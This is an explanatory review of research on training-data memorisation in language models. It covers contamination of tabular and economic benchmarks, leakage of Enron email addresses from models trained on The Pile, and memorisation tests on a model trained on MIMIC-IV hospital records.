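Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, devised four tests of whether a model has memorised a table and ran them on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The tests rely on the fact that a table usually circulates as a CSV file, which is plain text with one row per line and commas between the values. The fourth row of the Adult file begins:

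`53, Private, 234721, 11th`

This person was 53, worked for a private employer and had schooling up to 11th grade. The third value, 234721, is a survey weight, which the bureau uses to scale its sample up to the whole population. Nobody could work out this number from the rest of the row, so a model that supplies it has very probably memorised it.

| Test | What the model gets | What it must supply | GPT-4 on Adult |
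|---|---|---|---|
| Header | The opening rows, cut off partway through one | The rest of that row and the next | Passed |
| Row completion | Several rows from a random place in the file | The whole of the next row | 0 of 250 |
| Feature completion | One row without its weight | The weight | 0 of 250 |
| First token | Several rows from a random place in the file | The start of the next row | 68 of 250 |

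In one example of the header test, the prompt contained two complete rows and most of the third. The model finished the third row and wrote out the fourth, including the weight. The opening of the file was therefore almost certainly in the training corpus, probably many times. This doesn't show that the model memorised the rest, because programming tutorials often print only the first few rows of a table.

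The row completion test gives a model consecutive rows from the middle of a file and has it write out the next row in full. A pass is strong evidence of memorisation only if the rows are hard to guess. For example, one of GPT-4's rare successes on a table of FICO credit records was a duplicate row that just repeated the number -9.

A feature completion test would give the model everything about the 53-year-old except the weight. GPT-4 got none of 250 weights right. In a published sample of its answers, the 53-year-old's weight, 234721, seems to appear repeatedly for other people's rows, so the model may have been repeating values from the opening rows that it had memorised.

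In the first-token test, the model has to give only the start of the person's age. Adult's rows are in random order, so the earlier rows contain no clue, and a model that does better than always guessing the most common answer must have memorised something. GPT-4 was right 27% of the time, compared with 26% for that guess. Failing these three tests doesn't prove that GPT-4 had memorised nothing beyond the opening, since a different prompt might have elicited more.

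In an earlier paper with the same main title, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) distinguish memorisation from knowledge of a table, such as its column names, and from learning its statistical patterns. GPT-4 had knowledge of the Adult dataset, as it could list the possible occupations. It had also learned the dataset's patterns, as it could generate invented people whose characteristics were related in much the same way as in the real data.

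### Scores on memorised and new tables

GPT-4 had memorised several smaller tables much more fully. It completed 125 of 136 rows of Iris, a table of flower measurements, and 222 of 250 rows of a Titanic passenger list. It also supplied 243 of 250 missing values in a diabetes table that a US government health institute collected in 1990. As with Adult, the model could continue the opening of California Housing, which comes from the 1990 census, but could not complete rows from further in. Size is a likely reason, since people often copy all 150 rows of Iris into a web page but rarely copy all 20,640 rows of California Housing.

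To measure the effect on scores, Bordt and colleagues gave each model 20 example rows with their answers and asked it to predict the answers for other rows. They disguised the tables by slightly changing and rounding the numbers and rewording the labels, so that "United-States" became "USA". In a further version, they replaced the column names with X1, X2 and so on, and rescaled the values. They did the same with new tables, including two from the Census Bureau's 2022 American Community Survey (ACS). One of these, ACS Income, resembles Adult by design.

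| Table | What GPT-4 had memorised | Accuracy as published | Disguised | Names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | Most rows | 96% | 80% | 65% |
| Wine | About half the rows | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| Adult | Opening rows | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| ACS Income | Nothing detected | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| ACS Travel | Nothing detected | 62% | 65% | 48% |

GPT-4 scored about six percentage points lower on average when the five popular tables in this comparison were disguised. Disguising the new tables made no consistent difference. The Titanic result shows how misleading contamination can be. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, gets 79% on that table. GPT-4 beat it by 17 points on the published version but by only one point on the disguised version.

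The disguise lowered accuracy by only two points on Adult and one point on ACS Income, a difference small enough to be chance. A few memorised rows can't help much with a table of tens of thousands of rows. So there is good evidence that Adult was in the training corpus, but little that this inflated GPT-4's score. Accuracy fell much further on both census tables when the column names were removed. This suggests that the model was mainly using general knowledge about how education and working hours relate to income, which is a legitimate skill.

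*FlexTab* (2026), a paper on a small model built for tables, also found that contamination need not raise scores. It reports much more contamination in a collection of tables where the model did relatively badly than in one where it did well.

Researchers still evaluate tabular language models on Adult and other tables that have been online for years, but *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) found only one paper on these models that explicitly dealt with contamination. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) proposes a simple check. With Iris, a researcher would show the model examples of two species and then ask it to classify flowers of the third. A program that relied only on the examples would never name the third species, but the language model in the study named the missing class almost every time on Iris and on a breast cancer table.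 This check can't separate memorised rows from general knowledge, because a model shown only benign tumours may still name "malignant" as the alternative without having memorised the table.

### Growth, inflation and unemployment from memory

Small models couldn't recall obscure figures from data.gov.uk, but a large model can recall well-known ones very precisely. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the name of a US statistic and a date, and asked for the value. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The table gives the model's average error in percentage points.

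| Statistic | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The US government publishes the unemployment rate to one decimal place, so an average error of 0.03 means that most of the 405 monthly answers were exactly right. Between October 2014 and September 2023, the average error for the monthly change in the number of people on payrolls rounded to zero. The later period covers only 17 months and six quarters of GDP, but the contrast is too large to attribute to chance.

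This undermines a common way of testing forecasts. An economist normally tests a method by giving it the data available in, say, 2007 and comparing its forecast with what happened in 2009. If θ stands for the model's actual parameters and θₜ for the ones it would have had if training had stopped in 2007, the test needs the first of these answers but gets the second:

- wanted: answer(question; θₜ)
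- obtained: answer(question + "use nothing after 2007"; θ)

Telling a model to forecast as if it were 2007 changes the prompt but not the model's parameters, so a correct forecast could come from skill or from memory. A wrong one could be a real forecasting error or an imitation of what a forecaster in 2007 would have said. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no set of such answers is enough to tell which explanation is correct.

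They also told GPT-4o to use nothing after 2010, then asked for the GDP growth rate in each quarter and counted an answer as accurate if it fell on the correct side of 2.5%. When the instruction was in the system message, the standing directions that a developer gives a model, accuracy was 97.6% for quarters up to 2010 and 98% for later ones. The instruction had more effect in the user's message, where the model declined to answer for 32 of 50 later quarters and was accurate on about two-thirds of the rest. So the instruction can change what the model does, but a refusal or a worse answer doesn't show that the model has stopped using what it memorised.

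Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, found the same weakness in the newer open-weight models Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. One of their prompts is set in May 2005 and tells the model to ignore everything it knows from after May 2002. It gives the current interest rate, growth and inflation, and asks for the interest rate a year later. A second prompt has the same instruction and figures but is set in 2030. A model that obeyed the instruction should give the same spread of forecasts for both. Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 forecasts per prompt for each of 80 dates, and all three models failed this test.

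In one reply to the 2005 prompt, Kimi-K2 forecast 5%, citing how the Federal Reserve had raised rates in the 1990s. The rate in May 2006 was 5%. The argument is reasonable, but the reply doesn't show whether the model used it to reach the forecast. The fake-date test also has a weakness, because a model might respond to the year 2030 for reasons unrelated to memory. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this and found that differences between dates were mostly smaller when no hindsight was available.

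### Whether models can forecast

*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, evaluates forecasts of US inflation that ChatGPT made before the figures came out. These real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date, although its "forecasts" for past periods were about as good as existing benchmarks.

Memorisation doesn't always make a measurable difference. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, asked seven open models whether economic growth in a given quarter was above 2%. Six did better than models whose training had ended before that quarter, so they had memorised something about which years were strong. But when the seven models read Federal Reserve documents as part of a system for estimating current growth, hindsight gave no clear benefit. The estimated gains were a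 few percent, too small to detect with the available data, which could reveal only improvements of roughly 9% to 13% or more in the typical error. The models were also fairly small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

The same study found that some models do better than chance on quarters they can't have seen. The usual score for this kind of question is the probability that a model ranks a random strong quarter above a random weak one, so chance is 0.5. A model trained only on text up to 2011 scored 0.60 on the years from 2012 to 2024, apparently because of general leanings about dates and eras. A score slightly above chance is therefore poor evidence of memorisation. This is much less of a problem for GPT-4o's results, since a general leaning can't produce unemployment rates to the right decimal place.

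### Fresh data, hidden data and dated models

The most reliable remedy is to test on figures that haven't been published yet. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models with web search estimate 16 US indicators every hour until the official release, for periods from November 2025 to March 2026. Overall, GPT-5 tied with the consensus of professional economists, a much better result than the San Francisco paper's. One possible reason is that *ChatMacro* tested only inflation, on which most of the models in the live test also trailed the professionals. When Zhao and colleagues let the models continue for five days after a release, the estimates jumped to the published number, so such a test stops working soon after the figures come out. New figures also arrive slowly, with only four quarters of GDP a year, so it takes years to tell whether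 a model forecasts well or has been lucky.

A second remedy is to hold test data back. The FICO table was free, but people had to sign an agreement to get it, and tests showed no sign that GPT-4 had memorised it. GPT-4 had learned the column names, which public papers had discussed. Even a modest barrier may keep rows out of a corpus, at least until somebody reposts them.

Other researchers control what goes into the model instead. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduced chatbots trained only on text from before a set year, starting with 1999. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve more, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. An economist who wants a forecast as of 2007 can get one from a model whose training data really ended that year. The drawback is that these models are less capable. The DatedGPT models have 1.3 billion parameters each, so their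 failure to forecast a recession would be little evidence of what a leading model could do.

*MACROCAST* (2026) uses no historical text. Its forecasting model learned from about ten million artificial data series, and then from simulations based only on economic data as it stood at the time. These simulations are possible only if someone has kept the old versions of the data.

### The choice for a statistics office

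A statistics office that publishes widely helps chatbots give correct answers, but it also makes its past figures useless for testing whether they can forecast. For headline figures, recall is mostly harmless. Unemployment in March 2015 is a public fact, and a person who asks for it is better off with the right number than with a refusal. Recall does harm when somebody presents it as forecasting or analysis, and the people who run forecasting or analysis tests can prevent that.

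However, recall is less dependable than GPT-4o's averages suggest. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found in *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve Board paper, that models were precise about some recent statistics but worse further back. The models also blended the first published figure with later revisions, so their answer may match neither. When GPT-4o had no data for a month, it usually guessed, and it gave an unemployment rate for all 17 months after its training data ended. Looking up the official figure avoids both errors. The case for recall is also much weaker for records about individual people, since nobody needs a chatbot to recite a census respondent's details.

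An office can keep tests possible without restricting publication. Every scheduled release is a fresh test until it comes out, and every new survey can supply a new table, as the 2022 survey did for ACS Income. Offices can also keep the figures as first published. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia does this in its Real-Time Data Set, which Lopez-Lira, Eliseev, Arunkumar and their colleagues all used. US agencies that overwrite their files make such studies much harder.

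For tables about people or households, an office could keep a small random sample of rows unpublished and test models on it. It would have to run the models on its own computers, or under a contract that bars the developer from keeping the test questions. Otherwise, each question would reveal an unpublished row to the developer.

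## The Enron emails, published by a US regulator

A language model does little harm by reproducing the unemployment rate, but it might do harm by reproducing a private person's phone number. Researchers have often studied this risk with the emails of Enron, a Houston energy company that collapsed in December 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US regulator, put the emails online in 2003, and they later became part of The Pile, a public dataset used to train language models. Researchers could therefore compare the output of these models with the original emails.

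### Twelve days online

FERC was investigating whether Enron and other traders had manipulated electricity and gas prices in the western United States. It collected company emails as evidence, then published them so people could see what its decisions were based on. Hemminger (2005), in *The U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's 2002 Investigation of Enron*, calls the release unusual and says it created the first large collection of real correspondence that anyone could study.

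FERC's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004) gives the timeline. On 5 March 2003, the commission announced its plan to release the data and allowed a week for comments. Eighteen organisations and a federal prosecutor responded, but Enron did not. FERC then agreed to hold back personnel information and gave companies three days to identify it. Only one company did so, and FERC published everything else on 26 March.

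Two days later, Enron filed the first of seven removal requests, and its employees began phoning FERC's hotline. The exposed details included Social Security numbers, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2003). FERC took the emails down on 7 April, the day an appeals court ordered them off the website.

Companies and individuals asked FERC to keep 124,697 different documents offline for good. Its staff finished reviewing them in February 2004, and the commission announced the results in three orders:

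| Order | Documents to restore | Documents to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 | 12,057 | 5,128 |
| December 2003 | 52,828 | 15,806 |
| March 2004 | 30,727 | 8,151 |
| Total | 95,612 | 29,085 |

The withheld documents contained Social Security numbers, home phone numbers, performance evaluations and personal photographs. Some were spam, so 29,085 is not a count of private documents. The totals also leave out changes made after Enron challenged some of the decisions. Even Enron found it hard to tell which of its own emails were private. FERC's *Order on Rehearing* (2004) records that Enron objected to releasing 4,169 documents from the December batch as personal, then cut the number to 1,250 after checking them.

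A bigger weakness was that FERC restored every email nobody had objected to. Objectors had ten days to write in and had to describe the document precisely enough for staff to find it. An employee's former wife whose divorce was mentioned in an email could have objected only if she knew the email existed.

### From the regulator to The Pile

FERC posted about 1.5 million emails, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2001 Topic Annotated Enron Email Data Set*. According to the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015), Leslie Kaelbling, a researcher at MIT, bought a copy, staff at the research institute SRI repaired its many faults, and William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University distributed the result. This version has about half a million messages from about 150 people, mostly senior managers. It has no attachments, and some messages are missing because employees asked for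 them to be removed.

Another copy still contained a lot of private data ten years after the release. EDRM (2013), a standards group for lawyers who search electronic evidence, cleaned it with the software company Nuix and found more than 10,000 items that needed removing. Of these, 572 contained Social Security or other national identity numbers, belonging to thousands of people in total, and 532 concerned highly personal subjects such as medical or legal matters. Another 60 contained credit card numbers, and some of those were staff contact lists with hundreds of cards each. EDRM no longer offers its two uncleaned versions, according to EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*.

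The Pile used the Carnegie Mellon edition. Many of the worst items Nuix found were spreadsheets, which that edition would have dropped with the other attachments. Nuix's counts therefore don't apply to The Pile, but details that people typed into the emails could still be in it.

EleutherAI, the research group that built The Pile, included the Enron emails because its other sources rarely contained examples of how people write emails. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) gives the emails a weight of 0.14% and includes each one twice in a full pass through the corpus. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) reports 517,401 of them. The datasheet, a standard questionnaire, acknowledges that EleutherAI did not notify the people in the data, gave them no way to revoke consent and did not analyse how the corpus might affect them. Its answer to whether the data could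 identify individuals is "Not applicable", which is hard to reconcile with half a million emails that have names on them.

EleutherAI's defence was that everything in The Pile was already widely available. The emails were, but someone who wanted a particular employee's phone number in 2003 had to look for it. A model trained on the emails might give the number to someone asking about something else.

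### What counts as memorised

Many studies use a definition from Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. A text s is extractable from a model f with k tokens of context if both of these are true:

- The training data contains a passage p, k tokens long, followed immediately by s.
- When f receives p and always picks the most probable next token, it outputs exactly s.

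Greedy decoding means always picking the most probable token. To illustrate the definition, suppose an email contains the line "From: Dana Whitlock [mailto:dwhit7@example.net]". The prefix p is the text up to and including "mailto:", and the true continuation s is the address. The line and the probabilities below are invented.

| Next token of the true address | Probability the model gives it |
|---|---|
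| d | 0.60 |
| whit | 0.70 |
| 7 | 0.55 |
| @ | 0.99 |
| example | 0.80 |
| .net | 0.97 |

Each token has a probability above one half, so greedy decoding picks all six and the address is extractable. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The chance of getting the whole address is then the product of the six probabilities, about 18%. Ten tries would give an 86% chance of seeing it at least once.

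Greedy decoding can also miss a memorised address. If the model gave "dana" a probability of 0.45 and "d" 0.40, greedy decoding would start with "dana" and fail. The address would not count as extractable, although random sampling would still produce it about 12% of the time.

### Model size, copies and context

Carlini and colleagues measured extractable text in GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on The Pile. They gave each model the beginning of a passage from the corpus and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Three things made this more likely:

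- **Model size:** a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points.
- **Copies:** the share rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 added about as much as going from 50 to 500.
- **Context:** the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

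These percentages come from a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages, so they show the trends but don't measure how much of The Pile a model memorised. The same study estimates that the largest model memorised at least 1% of the whole corpus.

Better prediction can't explain most of this. GPT-2, which was not trained on The Pile, completed about 6% of the test passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences and stock phrases that any model could continue.

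Emails are especially prone to repetition. The same message can be in the sender's folder and several recipients' folders, and every reply may quote it. A deduplication program that removes identical emails would keep replies that differ by a sentence, each with its copy of Dana Whitlock's address. Even thorough deduplication would not be enough to prevent memorisation, because models memorised some passages that had only a few copies.

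Small models can memorise secrets too if they have little else to learn from. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) reports training a separate small network on the emails of each Enron employee who had sent a Social Security or credit card number. The networks memorised three of these numbers.

### Recalling, linking and guessing

A model that outputs a correct email address may have recalled the text of an email word for word, or it may have learned to link a name to an address, so that it can answer a direct question about, for example, Dana Whitlock. It may also be guessing, so a correct address does not prove that the model memorised it. If her address were dana.whitlock@example.net, anyone who knew where she worked could probably work it out.

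In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) distinguished between these possibilities using 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails. They left out Enron's own addresses, which nearly all had the form first.last@enron.com. The results below are for a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters.

| What the model received | Correct addresses | Correct addresses with no standard pattern |
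|---|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address in the original email | 285 | 42 |
| "the email address of", the name, then "is" | 1 | 1 |
| An imitation of an email header, with the name | 40 | 4 |

The model recalled up to 8.8% of the addresses when given the original text, but it could link hardly any of them to a name. Some of the 285 correct addresses may be guesses, and the 42 that follow no standard pattern are the strongest evidence of recall. The imitation header did better than the plain question, probably because it resembled the training text. When Huang and colleagues tried the header on addresses outside the corpus, the success rate fell from 1.24% to 0.19%, so most of the 40 correct addresses it had produced depended on memory.

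*DecodingTrust*, a broad safety assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, repeated these tests a year later on about 3,300 pairs. OpenAI had not disclosed whether the emails were in the training data. Given the text before an address, GPT-3.5 completed at most 5.23% of the addresses and GPT-4 at most 3.97%. *DecodingTrust* (2023) suggests that these newer models did no better than the best GPT-Neo because they had learned to decline to complete unfinished text.

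GPT-4 did much better when the prompt included the domain, the part of the address after the @ sign. *DecodingTrust* treats this as evidence that larger models leak more. But Huang and colleagues had also tried a simple rule that built each address from the person's name, with no training on the emails. The examples in the table below are other people's names and addresses at the same domain.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | GPT-4 | Simple rule |
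|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 18.8% | 15.8% |
| One | 30.5% | 31.9% | 42.9% |
| Five | 37.1% | 48.2% | 46.9% |

The rule beat GPT-4 with one example and nearly matched it with five. The two studies used slightly different lists, so gaps of a point or two are not meaningful. GPT-4's 48% is therefore mostly evidence that the model is good at spotting patterns. GPT-4 got fewer than 1% of addresses right when the domain was unknown.

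Huang and colleagues concluded that the risk to any particular person was low. An attacker who relies on a model's recall needs the text that came before the address, and anyone who has that text can usually just read the address. This is a good argument while the original is online, but it is weaker once a publisher has withdrawn a document, as FERC did with thousands, because a model may still hold an address that is no longer easy to find. It also doesn't cover people who come across private details by accident.

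### Leaks that nobody asked for

All these tests tried to make models leak. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how often models copy training text when nobody is trying to extract it. They needed models whose complete training data was public, so they chose Comma (trained on the Common Pile), a Danish model built on Comma, and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They generated 10,000 outputs for each kind of prompt and searched the whole training corpus for matches. They compared the Danish model's outputs with two corpora, making four combinations of model and corpus in total.

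| Prompt | Outputs that copied at least 50 tokens in a row |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| A new sentence similar to the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9% to 41.4% |

Barmina and colleagues summarise such results as a propensity score. If u is the rate of copying without an attack and a is the rate under attack, the score is

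u / (u + a)

A score of 0.5 means the attack makes no difference. OLMo 3 copied long passages in 41.4% of outputs when given no prompt and in 9.0% when given the start of a training document, so its score is 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. Scores for everyday and similar sentences were between 0.04 and 0.22.

The 41.4% is less alarming than it looks. Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 of OLMo 3's unprompted matches and found that 72 were code or coding exercises. The other models mostly repeated licences, templates and formulaic notices from old newspapers. But repetition does not explain all the matches, because 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs contained a long passage that occurs only once in its corpus, compared with 5.1% of outputs under the attack.

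The rows for ordinary sentences are more relevant to someone worried about an old email, since few people send a model an empty prompt. Those rates are low, though 0.4% is still one output in 250. None of the three models had been further trained to be a chatbot, and that training could raise or lower the rates. It does not rule out extraction, since a 2026 study cited by Barmina and colleagues extracted books from commercial models. The experiment also did not test for personal details, so it can't show how often a model would output a phone number without being asked for one.

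Its threshold of 50 tokens would miss nearly every leaked email address, because most addresses are much shorter. But a lower threshold makes it harder to tell memorised text from text the model can produce without having trained on it. Barmina and colleagues quote figures from the 2026 work of Cooper and colleagues, in which an earlier OLMo model was tested with continuations of ten tokens and reproduced text from outside its training data about 24% as often as text from inside it. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.02% for text from outside and 0.74% for text from inside. A correct address is therefore much weaker evidence of memorisation than a correct 50-token passage, unless the researcher also makes a comparison like that of Huang and colleagues. Cooper and colleagues warn that litigants now often cite memorisation research without checking whether their own evidence came from a valid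 procedure.

Further training reduced the models' memorisation only slightly. The Danish model began as Comma and trained on another 30 billion tokens, a third of them from the original corpus. Given the start of a document from that corpus, it copied long passages in 11.4% of outputs, compared with 13.6% for Comma. Some developers now use training methods that reduce memorisation from the start.

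### Privacy rules borrowed from the courts

FERC released or withheld whole documents. California's attorney general and several other parties asked it to publish redacted versions of documents that mixed personal details with evidence. Courts have long redacted personal details. US federal rules require filers to shorten Social Security numbers to the last four digits and replace children's names with initials. Courts also use pseudonyms or seal the record in some kinds of cases.

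*Pile of Law*, a 2022 project by Peter Henderson and colleagues at Stanford University, used such rules to design privacy filters for training data. The project assembled about 256 gigabytes of legal and administrative text, including court opinions, contracts and agency decisions. It then used immigration decisions to train a small model that reads a paragraph with a person's name hidden and predicts whether that person should have a pseudonym.

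A filter that searches for strings shaped like phone numbers would miss an email about a colleague's divorce because it contains no numbers, while one that deleted every name would make the evidence against Enron's traders useless. A filter that considers context could in principle keep a trader's name in a message about electricity prices and remove it from a message about his marriage. But an immigration court's rules on what to hide may not suit office emails, and courts differ on those rules. Replacing a name also doesn't help much if the rest of the message makes the person obvious.

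### Redactions that failed

In recent releases, the US government has repeated FERC's mistake of publishing records before checking them for private details. In March 2025, the National Archives published files on the assassination of President John F. Kennedy without the redactions used in earlier releases. The files exposed the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people, some still alive.

Redactions can also fail for technical reasons. In December 2025, readers of the Justice Department's files on the financier Jeffrey Epstein found they could recover some blacked-out passages by copying and pasting them. A PDF file can store letters separately from the black box drawn over them, so software can still extract the hidden words. A developer that turns millions of PDFs into training data could collect these words without anyone noticing. Many of the Kennedy files are scans, which need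 character recognition first, but scanned text can still end up in training data, as it did with the 1950s articles behind "vegetative electron microscopy".

No developer is known to have documented training on either release, but this is weak reassurance because few developers publish their list of sources. The link between the Enron emails and particular models is known mainly because EleutherAI published its list. People whose numbers were in the Kennedy files could search an open corpus for them. With a closed model, they could only enter the text that comes before the number and see how the model continues it, which is a much weaker test.

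## What a model trained on MIMIC-IV hospital records reveals

Memorisation is harder to recognise in hospital records than in census survey weights, which a model could not work out without having seen them. A model that predicts diabetes for a patient with high blood sugar may have memorised that patient's record, or it may have learned that high blood sugar is a sign of diabetes. To tell the difference, researchers need the records the model was trained on. Hospitals seldom let outsiders see their records, but researchers can get access to MIMIC-IV, a dataset from a Boston hospital.

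### A hospital dataset for approved researchers

MIMIC-IV covers 364,627 people who went to the emergency department or an intensive care unit at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2008 and 2022. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) describe in *MIMIC-IV* how they de-identified the records. They removed the identifiers that US health privacy law lists, recorded everyone over 89 as 91, and shifted each patient's dates by a random number of days into the years 2100 to 2200. All of one patient's dates move by the same amount, so the gaps between events are still correct. Someone who knows that a neighbour had two operations twelve days apart could search the records for that gap.

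According to the MIMIC team's instructions, researchers must take a course in human-subjects research and sign a data use agreement to get the data. They can then download the records to their own computers instead of working in a secure data environment, so the protection depends on the agreement.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, used this access to test EHRMamba2. The model was trained on data from MIMIC-IV, so they could compare its output with the true records. EHRMamba2 represents a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results, with the time gaps between them, and continues the sequence much as a language model continues a sentence. The researchers prompted it with no patient information, a patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the patient's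 history. They then ran six tests, all assuming that an attacker can prompt the model but can't inspect its parameters.

### Measuring how close a generated history comes

The trajectory test measures how closely the generated history resembles the real one. Tonekaboni and colleagues used MedBERT, a model trained on health records, to turn each code into a list of numbers, so that codes with similar clinical meanings get similar lists. The test can then treat a model that names a similar antibiotic to the one in the record as nearly right, whereas counting exact matches would treat it as wrong.

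They then calculated an earth mover's distance, named after the least work needed to turn one pile of earth into another. For a generated history a and a real history b, it is

distance = minimum over T of Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ × d(aᵢ, bⱼ)

where d is small if two codes have similar meanings. Normally, Tᵢⱼ is how much of code i the calculation matches with code j. Tonekaboni and colleagues instead describe Tᵢⱼ as a time penalty that grows by 1 for every hour between the two codes. Taken literally, this would make any two codes from the same hour count as identical, so their program presumably applies the penalty on top of the matching.

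The researchers checked the distance measure on an invented 76-year-old patient with a urinary infection that led to sepsis. Replacing an antibiotic with an equivalent one produced a smaller distance than replacing it with an irrelevant drug, and unrelated patients were even further away.

For 3,000 patients from the training data, the generated histories were closer to the real ones when the prompt contained more codes. This is weak evidence of memorisation, because 50 codes contain a lot of information about someone's illness and any competent model would use it. The closest matches were the least worrying, because they were short histories full of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results.

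### Predicting sensitive diagnoses

For the sensitivity test, Tonekaboni and colleagues chose three groups of diagnoses whose disclosure could hurt someone: infectious diseases such as HIV and hepatitis, substance abuse, and mental health conditions such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They removed codes directly related to the condition from the prompt, generated many continuations, and flagged a patient if more than 30% of them contained the diagnosis. The middle columns give the published counts of positive predictions.

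| Diagnosis | Patients who have it | Age only | 10 codes | 20 codes | 50 codes | Precision, 50 codes | Recall, 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 5% | 0 | 6 | 8 | 23 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Substance abuse | 7% | 0 | 49 | 41 | 162 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Mental health | 6% | 0 | 8 | 11 | 202 | 0.72 | 0.11 |

An attacker who knows only a patient's age learns nothing from this model. For an attacker who has 50 codes, the paper reports 202 positive predictions for mental health conditions, with a precision of 0.721 and a recall of 0.114.

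These counts seem to include only the correct predictions. No whole number of correct answers out of 202 gives a precision of 0.721, but 202 out of 280 does, and the other rows fit the same pattern. The model therefore probably flagged about 280 patients, 202 of them correctly, and missed nearly 1,600 others who had such a diagnosis.

A precision of 0.72 is high for conditions that 6% of patients have, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at its predictions. To investigate that, Tonekaboni and colleagues looked at individual patients.

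### A low CD8 count and a history of falls

One prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in over 30% of its continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues call this meaningful reasoning because low CD8 counts are common in people with HIV. However, CD8 counts usually rise in HIV and fall only at a late stage. The test is still a clue whatever its result, because doctors mostly order it for people with a known or suspected immune problem. A model could therefore make this prediction for a patient it had never seen, and an attacker who already has the CD8 result already has most of the sensitive information.

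The other prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was transferred to the emergency department and left soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues see no relevant clue in the prompt and count this as a failed test that needs further investigation.

The case is reasonable to flag, but it isn't good evidence of memorisation. Falls are unusual at 48, and alcohol is a fairly common reason for them. About 7% of all patients in the test had a substance abuse diagnosis, so the model only had to learn that the rate is several times higher among middle-aged people who fall. The result is also barely above the 30% threshold, and with a few hundred continuations a difference of one point could easily be chance. As with the Enron email addresses, one check is to try similar histories from people outside the training data.

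An employer who used the model to guess that someone drinks would be invading that person's privacy whether the model had memorised the fact or inferred it from statistical patterns, but the remedies differ. Deleting the 48-year-old's record would help only if the model had memorised it. A statistical guess can affect people who were never in the dataset, so the only protection is to control who can use the model and for what.

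### Tests on the model's internal representations

Two of the tests deal with the model's internal workings. In one, the probing test, Tonekaboni and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict sensitive diagnoses from the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it calculates to represent a patient's history. The classifier scored between 0.50 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

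The paper concludes that extracting sensitive information from embeddings is difficult. But the histories that the model generated from the same 50 codes predicted the same diagnoses with scores of 0.72 to 0.75, so the information must be in the model. Many of the classifier's scores are exactly 0.500, as they would be if it gave every patient the same answer. The test worked on a toy model with a memorised pattern built in, so the method is sound in principle, but the result on EHRMamba2 may only show that the classifier was poor.

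The other internal test is membership inference. A model should assign fewer very low probabilities to the codes in a history it was trained on, so the researchers averaged the log probabilities of the least likely codes in each of 10,000 histories from inside and outside the training data. The training histories scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Changing the age and trying rare patients

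The perturbation test is meant to distinguish a model's memory of one patient from its general knowledge. The researchers change a personal detail in the prompt and leave the rest alone. If the sensitive prediction disappears, the model was probably relying on that patient's record. In the toy model, sequences beginning with the memorised pattern produced the secret digit every time, and changing the first digit cut the rate to about 2.5%.

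Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the age in EHRMamba2 prompts that had led to correct predictions of hepatitis C and alcohol abuse. The predictions stayed similar for similar ages, and alcohol abuse became less likely for older people. They take this as a sign that the model learned general trends, which is plausible. However, 50 codes can identify a patient without the age, so a model that had memorised someone's sequence of codes might predict the diagnosis whatever age the prompt gave, and so pass this test.

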